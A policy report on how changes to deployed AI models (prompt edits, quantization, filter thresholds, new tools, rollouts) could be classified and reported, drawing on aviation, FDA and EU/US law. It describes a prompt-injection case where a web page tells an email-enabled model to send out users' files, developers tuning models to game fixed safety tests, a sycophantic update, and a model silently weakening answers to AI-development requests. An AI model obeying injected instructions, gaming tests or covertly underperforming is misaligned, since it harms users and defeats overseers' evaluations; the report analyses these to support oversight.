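**Quantization.** Converting this model's 8-bit weights to 4 bits is a major change. The conversion adds no new knowledge or tools, but the 4-bit copy in the registry failed its bridging test, so the developer can't rule out an appreciable effect. The same conversion could be a minor change for another model if that model passed the test.

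The prompt edit in change 0187, which asked for shorter answers, stayed within the limits for both harmful answers and coding, so it can be classified as minor. Deleting the prompt's instructions on self-harm would be major, even if they were only a few words long, because the safety results may depend on them. Filling in today's date could be minor without a new test, like changing an aircraft setting within its verified range.

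Suppose the developer of Heron 3, which can already search the web, also lets it send email. An attacker could then put instructions on a web page telling Heron to send out a user's private files. The original tests were designed for a model that couldn't do this, so the change is significant, and the developer should test Heron against current standards for agents. EASA's rule on new connections to less protected networks would also support treating the change as significant.

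Loosening the input filter by raising its blocking threshold from 0.85 to 0.95 changes only one number, but it is a major change because the filter guards against the most serious harms. The developer could prepare for smaller adjustments by testing the system at 0.90 in advance. If the system is safe enough at 0.90, moving to 0.88 can be a minor change, because the filter at 0.88 blocks everything it would block at 0.90 and more.

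The developer should also add up the effects of successive changes, as EASA does with weight. Suppose 1.2% of the evaluated system's answers are harmful, and each of five prompt edits adds 0.8 percentage points. Every edit passes a two-point limit if the developer compares it only with the previous version, yet the final rate is 5.2%. The third edit fails if the developer instead compares each version with the evaluated system, because the rate has by then risen 2.4 points.

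### Predicting and measuring effects

These examples depend on measurements much more than aircraft classifications usually do. Other things being equal, an aircraft's stalling speed rises with the square root of its weight, so engineers can calculate that an aircraft 12% heavier will stall at a speed about 6% higher. They still run flight tests, but they have a good idea of what to look for and which parts to examine.

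Nobody has a comparable formula for a language model. Anthropic couldn't calculate how its length limit would affect Claude Code's performance, and its first tests didn't detect the drop. Areas of the model that a change leaves unaffected are also hard to identify, because the same weights produce answers about chemistry, code and self-harm.

An aircraft manufacturer classifies a change first, and the class determines how much evidence the change needs. But an AI developer often has to test a change before classifying it. A practical solution would be to run a short, fixed set of tests on every change to the model, its prompts or its tools, and treat the change as major if the results could exceed an agreed limit. Some changes, such as new weights, would always be major. Changes classed as minor should still go through a trial, because the short tests could miss an effect that nobody thought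 to measure.

The difference from aviation is one of degree. JATR distinguishes *complicated* systems, where effects are proportional to their causes, from *complex* ones, where a small cause can have a very large effect. Adding a crew makes an aircraft complex, even if the aircraft alone may only be complicated, and Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond to MCAS proved wrong. Conversely, engineers can predict the effects of some changes to AI systems without testing behaviour. Resharding, for example, leaves the tensors identical, and a fix to image-processing code shouldn't affect text-only requests if they never pass through that code. A regulator could accept such an analysis where engineers can trace the whole effect, and require measurements wherever a change alters the model's inputs or computations.

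## Change categories and pre-agreed changes for drugs and medical devices

The aviation classes determine who can approve a change and how much evidence it needs. US drug rules also determine when the changed product can go on sale. For medical devices that use AI, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a list of changes before the manufacturer makes any of them. An AI regulator could borrow both ideas, but advance approval suits some changes to a general-purpose model much better than others.

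### When a changed drug can go on sale

A drug's approval covers its ingredients, manufacturing process, quality tests, packaging and label. *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* (eCFR, 21 CFR 314.70) requires the manufacturer to tell the FDA about any change beyond the variations the approval allows. When it must do so depends on how likely the change is to harm the drug's identity, strength, quality, purity or potency.

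| Class | Potential for harm | When the changed drug can go on sale | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Substantial | After the FDA approves the change | A new sterilisation method |
| Moderate | Moderate | 30 days after the FDA receives notice, unless it objects | Finishing a protein drug at a larger scale on different equipment |
| Moderate, in a category the FDA has exempted from the wait | Moderate | As soon as the FDA receives notice | An extra quality test or a stronger warning |
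| Minor | Minimal | Immediately, with details in the next annual report | Less of an ingredient that affects only the colour |

During the 30 days, the FDA can reply that the change is actually major or that information is missing, and the manufacturer must then hold the product back. If the FDA rejects the change after sales have begun, it can order the manufacturer to stop distributing the drug. Even for a minor change, the annual report must include a full description, the date and the test data.

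Many of the changes that skip the wait make a drug safer or better controlled, so a delay would mainly hurt patients. An AI developer could likewise release a stricter filter at once and notify the regulator the same day. The regulator would have to define this class narrowly, because a stricter filter isn't always safer. For example, Opus 4.7's safeguards worsened its results in some hijacking tests. A 30-day wait would be hard to apply to a product that changes every week, but a regulator could keep the classes and shorten the wait to a few days.

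### Comparability

FDA's *Supplements and Other Changes to an Approved Application* (2004) states that manufacturers must assess the effects of a manufacturing change before they distribute the drug. They usually do this by showing that the drug is *comparable* before and after the change, meaning similar enough for the original clinical trial results to apply to both versions. They rarely repeat the trials.

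For a tablet from a new production line, a laboratory might dissolve 12 old and 12 new tablets and record the average percentage dissolved at several times. A common summary of the difference is the similarity factor:

f₂ = 50 × log₁₀(100 / √(1 + D))

Here D is the average squared difference between the two percentages. Identical results give an f₂ of 100. If the percentages differ by 10 points at every sampling time, D is 100 and f₂ is about 50, the usual pass mark.

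If laboratory tests can't settle the question, volunteers take both versions and researchers measure how much of the drug reaches the blood. The 90% confidence interval for the ratio of new to old must normally lie between 80% and 125%. A new tablet that delivers 94% as much, with an interval of 88% to 100%, passes, but one that delivers 84%, with an interval of 78% to 90%, fails because its interval extends below 80%. A change that needs such a study counts as major.

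Comparability works like a bridging test, but drug manufacturers have an advantage over AI developers. If the same molecule reaches the blood in the same amount and at the same speed, there is good reason to expect the same effects. No known measurement of a model's weights gives similar reason to expect the same behaviour once the weights have changed, so developers have to test the behaviour itself.

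### Change notices in electronics

Chip makers also change factories, materials and designs, and a customer may have already built the old chip into a car. No regulator reviews most of these changes. Suppliers send customers a *product change notice*, usually because a contract requires one. Many follow J-STD-046, a standard from the industry body JEDEC, which calls for at least 90 days' notice before the changed part ships. Customers can use the time to test samples, object, or stock up on the old part. A customer that doesn't acknowledge the notice within 30 days is treated as having accepted the change.

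A business that builds on a model through an API could ask for similar terms, with 90 days' notice of a new snapshot and access to both versions in the meantime. This would mostly help customers with bargaining power. They would also have to trust the supplier's judgement and honesty, because the supplier decides which changes are big enough to need a notice.

### Predetermined change control plans

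Drug manufacturers can ask the FDA to approve the tests and pass marks for a type of change in advance. An approved protocol may move later changes of that type into a less strict category. Under a rule in the eCFR, a manufacturer of biological products may sometimes ship the changed product as soon as the FDA receives its notice, if it has validated the change under such a protocol.

AI devices increased the need to agree on changes in advance. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, while developers expect AI software to change. A significant change would normally need a new application. In 2019 the FDA proposed the *predetermined change control plan*, and Congress gave it a legal basis in December 2022. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined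 Change Control Plan* (2024) set out what a plan should contain. The current version, from August 2025, is final guidance, which states the agency's recommendations but doesn't bind manufacturers.

A plan has three parts. The first, the *description of modifications*, lists a limited number of specific changes, such as retraining on more data or accepting images from another camera. The manufacturer states how often it expects to update the device, whether software will make the changes automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The changes must stay within the device's intended use.

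The *modification protocol* explains how the manufacturer will make and test each change. It covers the data, the retraining, the pass marks, and how users will receive and learn about the update. The manufacturer compares each new version with both the previous one and the version the FDA originally authorised, so a series of small drops in performance can't go unnoticed. If a version fails, the manufacturer must record the failure and may not release the change unless it finds a cause unrelated to the plan and the version passes a repeat test.

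In the *impact assessment*, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change individually, then considers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect.

Once the FDA has authorised the device together with its plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application. Departing from the plan would generally make the device legally "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA could seize it or seek a court order. The FDA also wants the label to describe the version in use, not future changes. Devices that must carry a unique identifier need a new one for each new version, so a hospital should be able to tell which version it has.

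Few manufacturers use these plans. Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). For 72% of the 43 plans, they found all three parts and a way of notifying users. They worked from FDA databases, so some of the missing parts may exist in documents that aren't public.

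Dabek and colleagues called the low use a missed opportunity and said the barriers were still unidentified. One likely barrier is that a plan can include only changes the manufacturer anticipates when it applies. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* notes that anticipating them is often impossible for innovative AI devices. Manufacturers also generally lock their models after authorisation, according to *AEGIS*, which reports that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices that use machine learning by June 2026.

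### Fibresolve

IMVARIA's Fibresolve analyses chest CT scans and reports whether they suggest idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring lung disease that is hard to tell apart from more than 200 others. The FDA authorised it in 2024. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) describe in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* how the company developed a second version under a plan they say was part of the original authorisation. The authors include IMVARIA staff.

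Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds another model that also takes the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air they can breathe out after a full breath), and combines the two models' results. If this information is missing, the software falls back to version 1, as it did for 29 of the 300 test patients. The name "Version 2" therefore covers two systems, so a patient's record should show which one produced the result.

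Under the plan, version 2 had to meet the original targets for the whole test group and show that it had not lost more than 10 percentage points of sensitivity (the share of true cases it finds) or specificity (the share of other patients it correctly leaves unflagged). IMVARIA ran both versions on the same 300 patients, none of whom were in the training data. Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6% and specificity from 86.6% to 88.0%. The two versions disagreed about ten patients, and version 2 was right about eight of them. The 95% interval for the change in sensitivity ran from −1.2 to +9.1 points. Version 2 passed easily, but the result doesn't prove that it is better.

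The test was weaker than the pass suggests. The FDA had already criticised, in *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve*, its public summary of the decision on version 1, the study that used these 300 cases. The scans dated from 2005 to 2018 and might not represent modern equipment, and the FDA disagreed with the study's main targets. It saw a "small probable benefit" and required a further study with modern scans. Reusing the old cases was a fair way to compare the two versions, but it gives little evidence of how version 2 performs on a new scanner. More than half of the scans also had thicker slices than the label allows. Among the 137 that fit the label, version 2 found 23 of the 40 true cases and version 1 found 22.

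The summary doesn't mention a plan, and it describes a CT scan as the device's only input, so outsiders have to rely on the company's account of what the FDA agreed to. The FDA's later guidance recommends that public summaries describe the planned changes, the tests and the pass marks. An AI regulator should require these details, because without them outsiders can't check whether an update stayed within its plan.

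### Why general-purpose models are harder

Fibresolve answers one question with either "suggestive" or "inconclusive". Doctors had diagnosed every test patient, with surgical tissue supporting the diagnosis in 95% of cases, so IMVARIA can give the same test to every future version. A general-purpose model has no equivalent test, because its users ask about almost anything and a fixed set of harmful requests becomes less useful as attackers invent new ways around the safeguards.

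Unexpected abilities are also a bigger problem for AI models than for medical devices. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a manufacturer retrains patient-monitoring software to make it more sensitive, then discovers that it can also predict crises. The plan doesn't cover prediction, so the manufacturer needs a new application before it can market the software for that use. Presumably the manufacturer could also leave the new ability unused. But if retraining made Heron 3 much better at virology, users could use the new skill as soon as the model went live, unless a filter blocked it.

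A bad change can also meet pre-agreed pass marks. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o did well on the company's standard tests, so a plan based on those tests would have permitted it. Retraining is a central use of these plans in medicine, but it is one of the changes they suit least for a general-purpose model.

A regulator reviewing the GPT-4o update separately might have relied on the same tests and missed the sycophancy too, so the example supports trials and rollback more than it supports approving every change individually. Plans also help with verification, because the developer commits to its pass marks before seeing the results and can't loosen them afterwards. An inspector who finds an unfamiliar prompt on a server can check whether the plan allows it and whether the developer has a record of the required test.

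### A possible plan for Heron 3

A plan would work best for changes that keep the original weights or derive new ones directly from them. The whole 95% confidence interval must meet the pass marks below, and every comparison is with the evaluated system.

| Planned change | What the plan allows | Pass marks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt edits | Changes to tone, length and layout, but not to self-harm instructions or tool permissions | Harmful answers rise by at most 2 points; coding success falls by at most 2 |
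| Quantization | Conversion of the approved weights to 4 bits or more, with a listed converter | Registrar gets the same hash by repeating the conversion; same limits as for prompts, plus a limit of 3 points on any change in biology scores |
| Filter threshold | Any setting up to 0.90 for input filter 12 | Developer tests 0.90 in advance |
| Filter retraining | New examples of attacks, with no change to the list of prohibited subjects | Filter catches at most 1 point fewer attacks from a hidden set; wrongly blocks at most 1 point more harmless requests |

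The threshold and retraining rows need separate tests because a retrained filter may score requests differently. A threshold of 0.90 could then let through requests that filter 12 would have blocked.

The plan should also require a record of every failed attempt. Suppose a prompt edit would raise harmful answers by exactly two points. A test based on a 95% interval would wrongly pass it about 2.5% of the time. If the developer tried 20 such edits and tested each independently, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. An edit that passes after many failures should therefore be tested again with fresh questions, and should go through a trial even if it passes that second test.

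The plan couldn't cover a model from a new training run, a new tool such as email, or a version for children. Each would need new evidence, and the developer may not know beforehand what to test. Medical plans have similar limits. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* says they don't give blanket permission for autonomous learning, new intended uses or unrestricted model replacement. The FDA will consider plans for devices that update themselves, but it suggests firm boundaries on the updates. The EU AI Act also exempts changes that a provider defined at the first assessment, though *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be.

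Light fine-tuning is a harder case. A regulator could leave it out of the first plan and have the developer submit each fine-tuned version separately, along with a prediction of its effects. If the predictions proved accurate in trials over a year or two, the regulator would have some basis for adding small, well-defined kinds of fine-tuning to the plan.

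## Duties to report changes to an AI model

The change plan for Heron 3 is only a proposal, since no regulator yet approves such plans for general-purpose models. By December 2026, the EU and California had laws that could require a developer to report a change, and New York's was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Under all three laws, the duty to report depends on terms such as "substantial" or "material", and the developer usually decides first whether a change qualifies.

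### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU AI Act has separate rules for AI systems, which are products with a particular purpose, and general-purpose models, which companies build into many products. Its strictest rules for the systems it allows cover "high-risk" uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists examples such as software that sorts job applicants' CVs or scores people for loans. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a *conformity assessment*, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight.

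Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act (reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 43*) requires a new assessment of a high-risk AI system after a "substantial modification", even if the only user is an existing customer. Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Changes planned and assessed at the start are therefore exempt, much like those in the FDA's pre-agreed plans.

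The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that call for a new assessment. It sets a lower bar than Article 3(23) because it covers any change that *may* affect compliance. This difference matters for prompt edits because their effects are hard to predict. Recitals help courts interpret a law but aren't binding, so a provider could test a new prompt itself, conclude that the system still complies, and carry on without a new assessment.

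These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as surgical robots.

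Most systems already on the market when the rules take effect will be exempt unless their design later changes significantly. This gives providers a reason to call their updates insignificant. Aircraft manufacturers have a similar incentive when an older design can stay under older safety rules.

### General-purpose models in the EU

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring earlier models into compliance. Article 53 requires providers to keep their technical documentation up to date and, on request, give it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. They must also inform companies that build on the model. The European Commission (2025) included both duties in the transparency chapter of its Code of Practice.

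Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four duties: evaluating the model, reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, and protecting the model from theft and attack. None of these is a general duty to report changes, so most of the detail on reporting changes comes from the Code.

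The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission can request information, demand access to a model or order a recall. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office can therefore ask for the internal change logs that the Silent Updates Scorecard couldn't cover.

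A company that modifies someone else's model can become a provider itself. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines set the indicative threshold for this at one third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵. Fine-tuning with 10²⁰ operations, a hundred-thousandth of that threshold, can be enough to remove most of a model's refusals. The threshold may be a reasonable way to decide who should write the documentation, but it is a poor indicator of whether a modified model is still safe. Abraham and Bucknall also point out that the threshold mainly concerns fine-tuning and leaves out many changes to the surrounding software.

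### Model Reports under the Code of Practice

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* explains how providers of systemic-risk models can meet their duties. Signing is voluntary, and following the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. Signatories promise to send the AI Office a Model Report for each model they put on the market. Four of the chapter's measures concern changes.

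**Measure 7.1** requires the report to describe every version of the model on the market or in use, including how their safeguards and risks differ. The report must also include the system prompt. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 would count as two versions of one model, because the Code's glossary treats copies with different tools or safeguards as versions. The report gives the AI Office part of a manifest, but the Code doesn't require hashes, so the report can't prove which weights a description refers to.

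**Measure 7.2** requires the provider to explain why the model's risks are acceptable and to list foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. For Heron 3, one condition might be that the input filter catches less than 95% of a set of known attacks. Stating the condition in advance makes it harder for the provider to excuse a worse result later. But the Code doesn't require numbers, and people could easily disagree about whether a condition such as "a serious decline in filter performance" had been met.

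Under Measure 7.6, the provider must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" this explanation. Possible grounds include a listed condition coming true, a serious incident, or a material change in abilities after more training or access to new tools. Before releasing a deliberate change that requires an update, the provider must finish the update and a full risk assessment. For other causes, it must finish the update within a "reasonable amount of time".

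Providers must also update the reports on their most capable models every six months. They can skip an update if the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed, if a more capable model is due in less than a month, or if the "similarly safe" exemption applies. Each update needs a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed.

Under Measure 7.7, a provider should give the AI Office its report, normally unredacted, by the time the model goes on the market, and any update within five business days of the update being "confirmed". An update is confirmed once the provider's managers have approved it, so a slow internal review delays the deadline. The provider can take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim report explaining why the risks are acceptable and the Office considers it to be acting in good faith.

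These measures can leave the AI Office with an outdated system prompt. Change 0187, which told Heron 3 to give shorter answers, passed its tests and so wouldn't require an update. The AI Office could have the old prompt on file for six months, or longer if the provider can skip the regular update. An inspector who compared the report with the running service would find a mismatch, but the provider wouldn't have broken any commitment.

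New weights can also go unreported if the developer misjudges their effects. OpenAI expected its April 2025 GPT-4o update to be subtle, so under Measure 7.6 it could have concluded that no new report was necessary.

### The "similarly safe" exemption

A provider can skip some of the work for a model that is no riskier than an older one it has already assessed, called a *safe reference model*. The older model must have gone through the full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. The provider must also know the older model well and have no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

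For each risk, the new model qualifies if it meets three conditions. First, the provider foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm. Second, it scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless increases. Third, no known difference between the models, including in safeguards, could foreseeably raise the risk materially.

A model that qualifies for a given risk doesn't need outside evaluators to test it for that risk. If it qualifies for every identified risk, the provider can also skip the six-monthly update. If the reference model later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

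The third condition is essential because benchmarks mostly measure ability. The 4-bit copy of Heron 3 might score slightly lower than the original in biology and so pass the second condition. But it failed its bridging test on harmful answers, which a provider would have to consider under the third condition.

The Code doesn't make clear whether a model covered by the exemption can become the reference for the next one. If it can, small increases in risk could accumulate unless the AI Office requires every comparison to be with a fully assessed model.

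### California and New York

California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, covers developers of "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. By the time it deploys a new frontier model, or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one, a developer must publish a transparency report. The report includes the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report.

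SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a model meets that description. California's attorney general can compare a developer's decision with its stated criteria and seek up to $1 million per violation, but this works only if the criteria are specific. The developer's report also doesn't have to name a snapshot or give a hash, so a system card with the same naming problem as GPT-5's could still comply.

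New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The original bill would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments in 2026 replaced much of it with rules modelled on California's, including the requirement to report on substantially modified models. New York will require developers to report incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days for most incidents.

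### What the rules mean for four common changes

The table shows how these rules would apply to four changes to Heron 3. The first column of rules covers the case where a company uses Heron in a high-risk product, such as a CV sorter. The entries are interpretations, because regulators and courts have barely begun to apply these rules.

| Change | EU high-risk rules, from December 2027 | EU Code of Practice | California and New York |
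|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt edit | New assessment if the edit affects compliance or changes the product's purpose | Update only if the edit materially undermines the safety explanation | Probably no report, because the model itself is the same |
| Filter change | New assessment if the product needs the old filter to comply | Update before release if a looser filter undermines the explanation; usually none for a stricter one | Probably no report, even for a looser filter |
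| New router | Likely to need one if it changes the software architecture and affects compliance | Update if it materially changes how products use the model | Probably no report, unless it introduces a new or substantially modified model |
| Quantization | New assessment if lower accuracy or reliability affects compliance | A new version to describe; immediate update only if the effect on safety is material | Depends on the developer's criteria |

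The Commission's compute threshold covers none of these changes, because they involve little or no training. The high-risk rules could cover the most changes, but they apply to the company selling the CV sorter, which may not know that Heron's developer has changed a filter.

### Three proposed triggers

Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing vague terms such as "material change" with three kinds of trigger. One of these, a *capability trigger*, would require a full re-evaluation if a model's benchmark scores moved past a set limit, its refusals changed significantly on a fixed set of safety tests, or it gained a dangerous new ability.

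A *drift trigger* would require the developer to update its documentation when the model's answers to a large set of prompts changed by more than an agreed amount. For example, a program could measure changes in the meaning of the answers, or in how often the model follows a required format.

Under a *component trigger*, the developer would have to log and disclose, within a fixed period, every change to prompts, filters, retrieval, routing, tools, tokenizers or computing limits. This would have covered Anthropic's changes to Claude Code's default reasoning effort and answer length.

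The main objection is that developers might tune their models to the tests. A company could train a model to keep refusing the prompts in a fixed safety set while its behaviour elsewhere got worse. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge this risk and suggest changing the tests regularly or giving trusted outsiders secret ones, but they don't expect either measure to remove the problem. A regulator could also compare results on public and secret prompts of similar difficulty. If a model gave harmful answers to 1% of the public prompts and 4% of the secret ones, the regulator would have reason to ask the developer to explain the difference.

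The component trigger depends on whether developers made a change, not on a test score, so they can't avoid it by tuning the model. But someone has to check that the log is complete. The proposed list also leaves out the weights and their precision, so quantization would have to be reported only if the other triggers detected an effect. Adding any change to the weights to the list would fix this with little extra work.

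The proposal would also legally protect outsiders who run benchmarks in good faith, because terms of service can discourage such tests. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause on competing products, and press reports listed benchmarking among the concerns.

### A bias that changed under the same name

The case for triggers depends partly on how quickly test results go out of date. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) measured this by repeating a fairness audit over 13 months. Models from five providers received a start-up's pitch and a short profile of its founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. The founders differed only in gender, origin and university. The study made 248,400 API calls in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026.

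Of the four models tested in 2025, only OpenAI's gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 was still available under the same name a year later. Facchini sent it the same 5,400 prompts in each round. In 2025, the model offered founders from elite universities about €17,000 more on average than founders from less prestigious ones. By September 2026, the difference was about €13,000. Measured in standard deviations of the amounts offered, the difference fell from 0.47 to 0.37, and it was 0.38 five weeks later.

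The evidence that this premium shrank is fairly weak. The fall is statistically significant if every call counts as a separate observation, but the study used only 36 founder names, and a stricter test that allows for this doesn't confirm the fall. That test does find a change in the overall pattern when it combines the university premium with eight other effects of gender, origin and university country (p = 0.005).

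Facchini also can't say what caused the change. OpenAI could have changed the serving software or replaced the model, and the 2025 records don't include the model name returned with each answer. Facchini can't rule out ordinary variation either, because the study repeated each 2026 test only once. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks under an unchanged name, and this rise did pass the stricter test.

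Replacing a model had clearer effects. DeepSeek-V3.1 funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than other founders and, among funded founders, gave them about €30,000 more. For its successor, the gap was 33 points in funding decisions but only about €9,000 in amounts. An auditor who remeasured only the amounts would have reported a big improvement.

### Notice periods

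Facchini also examined 43 passages from the documents of the five providers and Together AI, which hosted the DeepSeek models. The minimum notice they promise before retiring a generally available model ranges from none to six months:

| Company | Stated minimum notice | Notice for a model in the study |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for GPT-4.1 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for Mistral Large 2411 |
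| Anthropic | 60 days | None of its tested models was due to retire |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | Only a removal date for DeepSeek-V3.1 |
| Google | None for stable versions | 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |

OpenAI and Mistral each gave half the notice they had promised. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason. None of the contracts guarantees that a particular model will stay the same, and companies can edit the documents that contain the notice periods. One person coded the passages with help from a language model, so some classifications could be wrong, although each links to its source.

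These periods cover retirement, and customers may get no notice of other changes. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. It disclosed the switch in its changelog, but the responses didn't show it. OpenAI says in its documents that it makes infrastructure changes a few times a year that can alter a model's output, but it doesn't give dates.

### Re-audits after changes

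New York City requires a bias audit of automated hiring tools and accepts each audit for up to a year. By June 2026, two of the four models in the study had been retired, and Together AI had withdrawn a third from the service the study used. If a similar rule had covered investment software, a September 2025 audit of any of these three models would still have been valid, and a fund that had switched to a replacement could have kept presenting it.

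Facchini argues that a retirement notice, a redirect or a new version identifier should each trigger a new audit. For this to work, providers would have to announce model changes and identify the exact version in every response. The EU AI Act requires the seller of a high-risk system to monitor it throughout its life, but according to Facchini, the Act sets no notice period for changes to the underlying model.

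Another option is to audit many models from the same provider or industry together. The premium for elite universities was positive in all 16 test runs with the original pitch, so a finding that it was positive would have remained true. However, the size of the premium varied too much for one audit to cover all the runs.

Triggers for a new audit would have worked well for the DeepSeek and Google replacements, which the companies disclosed. They would have missed whatever happened to GPT-4.1, because nobody announced a change and the name stayed the same. Regulators should therefore also keep a maximum age for audits, though they can't demand a full audit after every prompt edit.

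A company could instead run a small test every month and a full audit after any major announced change or suspicious result, but the small test would miss modest changes. With 5,400 calls in each round, Facchini's design could reliably detect a change of about 0.10 in the university premium, roughly the change it found in GPT-4.1. A monthly test with a quarter as many calls would reliably detect only changes at least about twice that size.

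## Staged rollouts, A/B tests and several variants in service at once

Facchini's audits compared the systems served under the same model name on different dates. But two people using the same product on the same day can also get answers from different systems, because providers often run several versions at once. An approval of "Heron 3" therefore has to specify which versions it covers.

Suppose Heron 3's provider is serving three snapshots, two system prompts and two input filters. If every combination is possible, there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 systems, or 24 if the provider offers each at both 8-bit and 4-bit precision. The developer could test every component separately and still miss a bad combination, because a prompt that corrects one snapshot's answers about self-harm may do little for another's.

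### Why providers run several versions

In a *staged rollout*, the provider gives a new version to a small share of users and increases the share in steps if nothing goes wrong. This limits the harm from a fault while giving the provider a chance to find it. Suppose Heron 3 handles 10 million conversations a day, and a fault causes a harmful answer in one in 10,000. A full release would produce 1,000 harmful answers a day, while a release to 2% of users would produce about 20, which could be enough for complaints or monitoring to reveal the fault within days.

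A provider can also release a model to selected organisations first. Anthropic released its first "Mythos-class" model in April 2026 to a limited group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure companies. Anthropic says it held back a general release of this class until it had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse.

An *A/B test* randomly assigns users to one of two versions and compares the results. Random assignment helps separate the effect of a change from other causes, such as a news event that alters what people ask about. Anthropic's June 2026 system card includes results from A/B tests it ran before deploying its new model, with 40,000 conversations per model on each of claude.ai and Claude Code. So some users were apparently talking to the new model before its release.

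Providers usually keep each user in the same group, so the product doesn't change from one message to the next. An inspector with one account could test for a week and see only one version. Overlapping experiments also make faults harder to trace, as Anthropic found with Claude Code in spring 2026.

Routers and fallbacks choose a model for each request. A router can send a sensitive question to the model that handles it best. A fallback passes the request to another model when a filter blocks the first model. The user gets an answer from a less capable model instead of a refusal, which makes a strict filter less frustrating.

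### Claude Fable 5, June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Its classifiers screened requests for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and *distillation* (using one model's answers to train another). When they flagged a request in Anthropic's apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no such fallback.

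Claude Mythos 5, which was for vetted partners, used the same weights with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic also planned a version for biology researchers, without the biology and chemistry safeguards. The launch announcement calls this version Fable 5 in one place and Mythos 5 in another, so the product name didn't reliably identify the configuration.

*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original system card on requests aimed at "frontier LLM development", such as building the systems that train large language models or designing AI chips. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make it less effective without telling the user. Anthropic could do this by changing the prompt, adding small fine-tuned components, or using steering vectors, which push a model's internal activity in a chosen direction. Anthropic said it was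 concerned that Fable 5 could help other developers build equally risky models without adequate safeguards.

Anthropic estimated that this would affect 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, at least 30% of their requests would have been affected (0.03 ÷ 0.1). The share would be smaller if they were heavier users than average, as they may well have been.

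Researchers objected almost immediately. WinBuzzer quotes the policy writer Dean W. Ball, who warned that the hidden safeguard could silently damage all sorts of work. It also reports concern that the safeguard could distort evaluations. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the researcher Nathan Lambert accepted Anthropic's right to use the visible filters but called the hidden safeguard damaging.

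The concern about evaluations was justified, because someone comparing models on code for training AI systems could have mistaken a deliberately weakened answer for a lack of ability. The error would have been most serious for an outside evaluator testing whether Fable 5 could speed up AI research, since the safeguard reduced that ability. The system card disclosed that Anthropic would weaken some answers, but nobody outside the company could tell which ones.

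Anthropic apologised within two days. It told Fortune (2026) that it had made the wrong tradeoff and would make the safeguard visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because attackers can probe it. Anthropic said a hidden one could cover a narrower set of requests, so it could release the safeguard quickly with few false positives. Under the new policy, flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason for refusing them.

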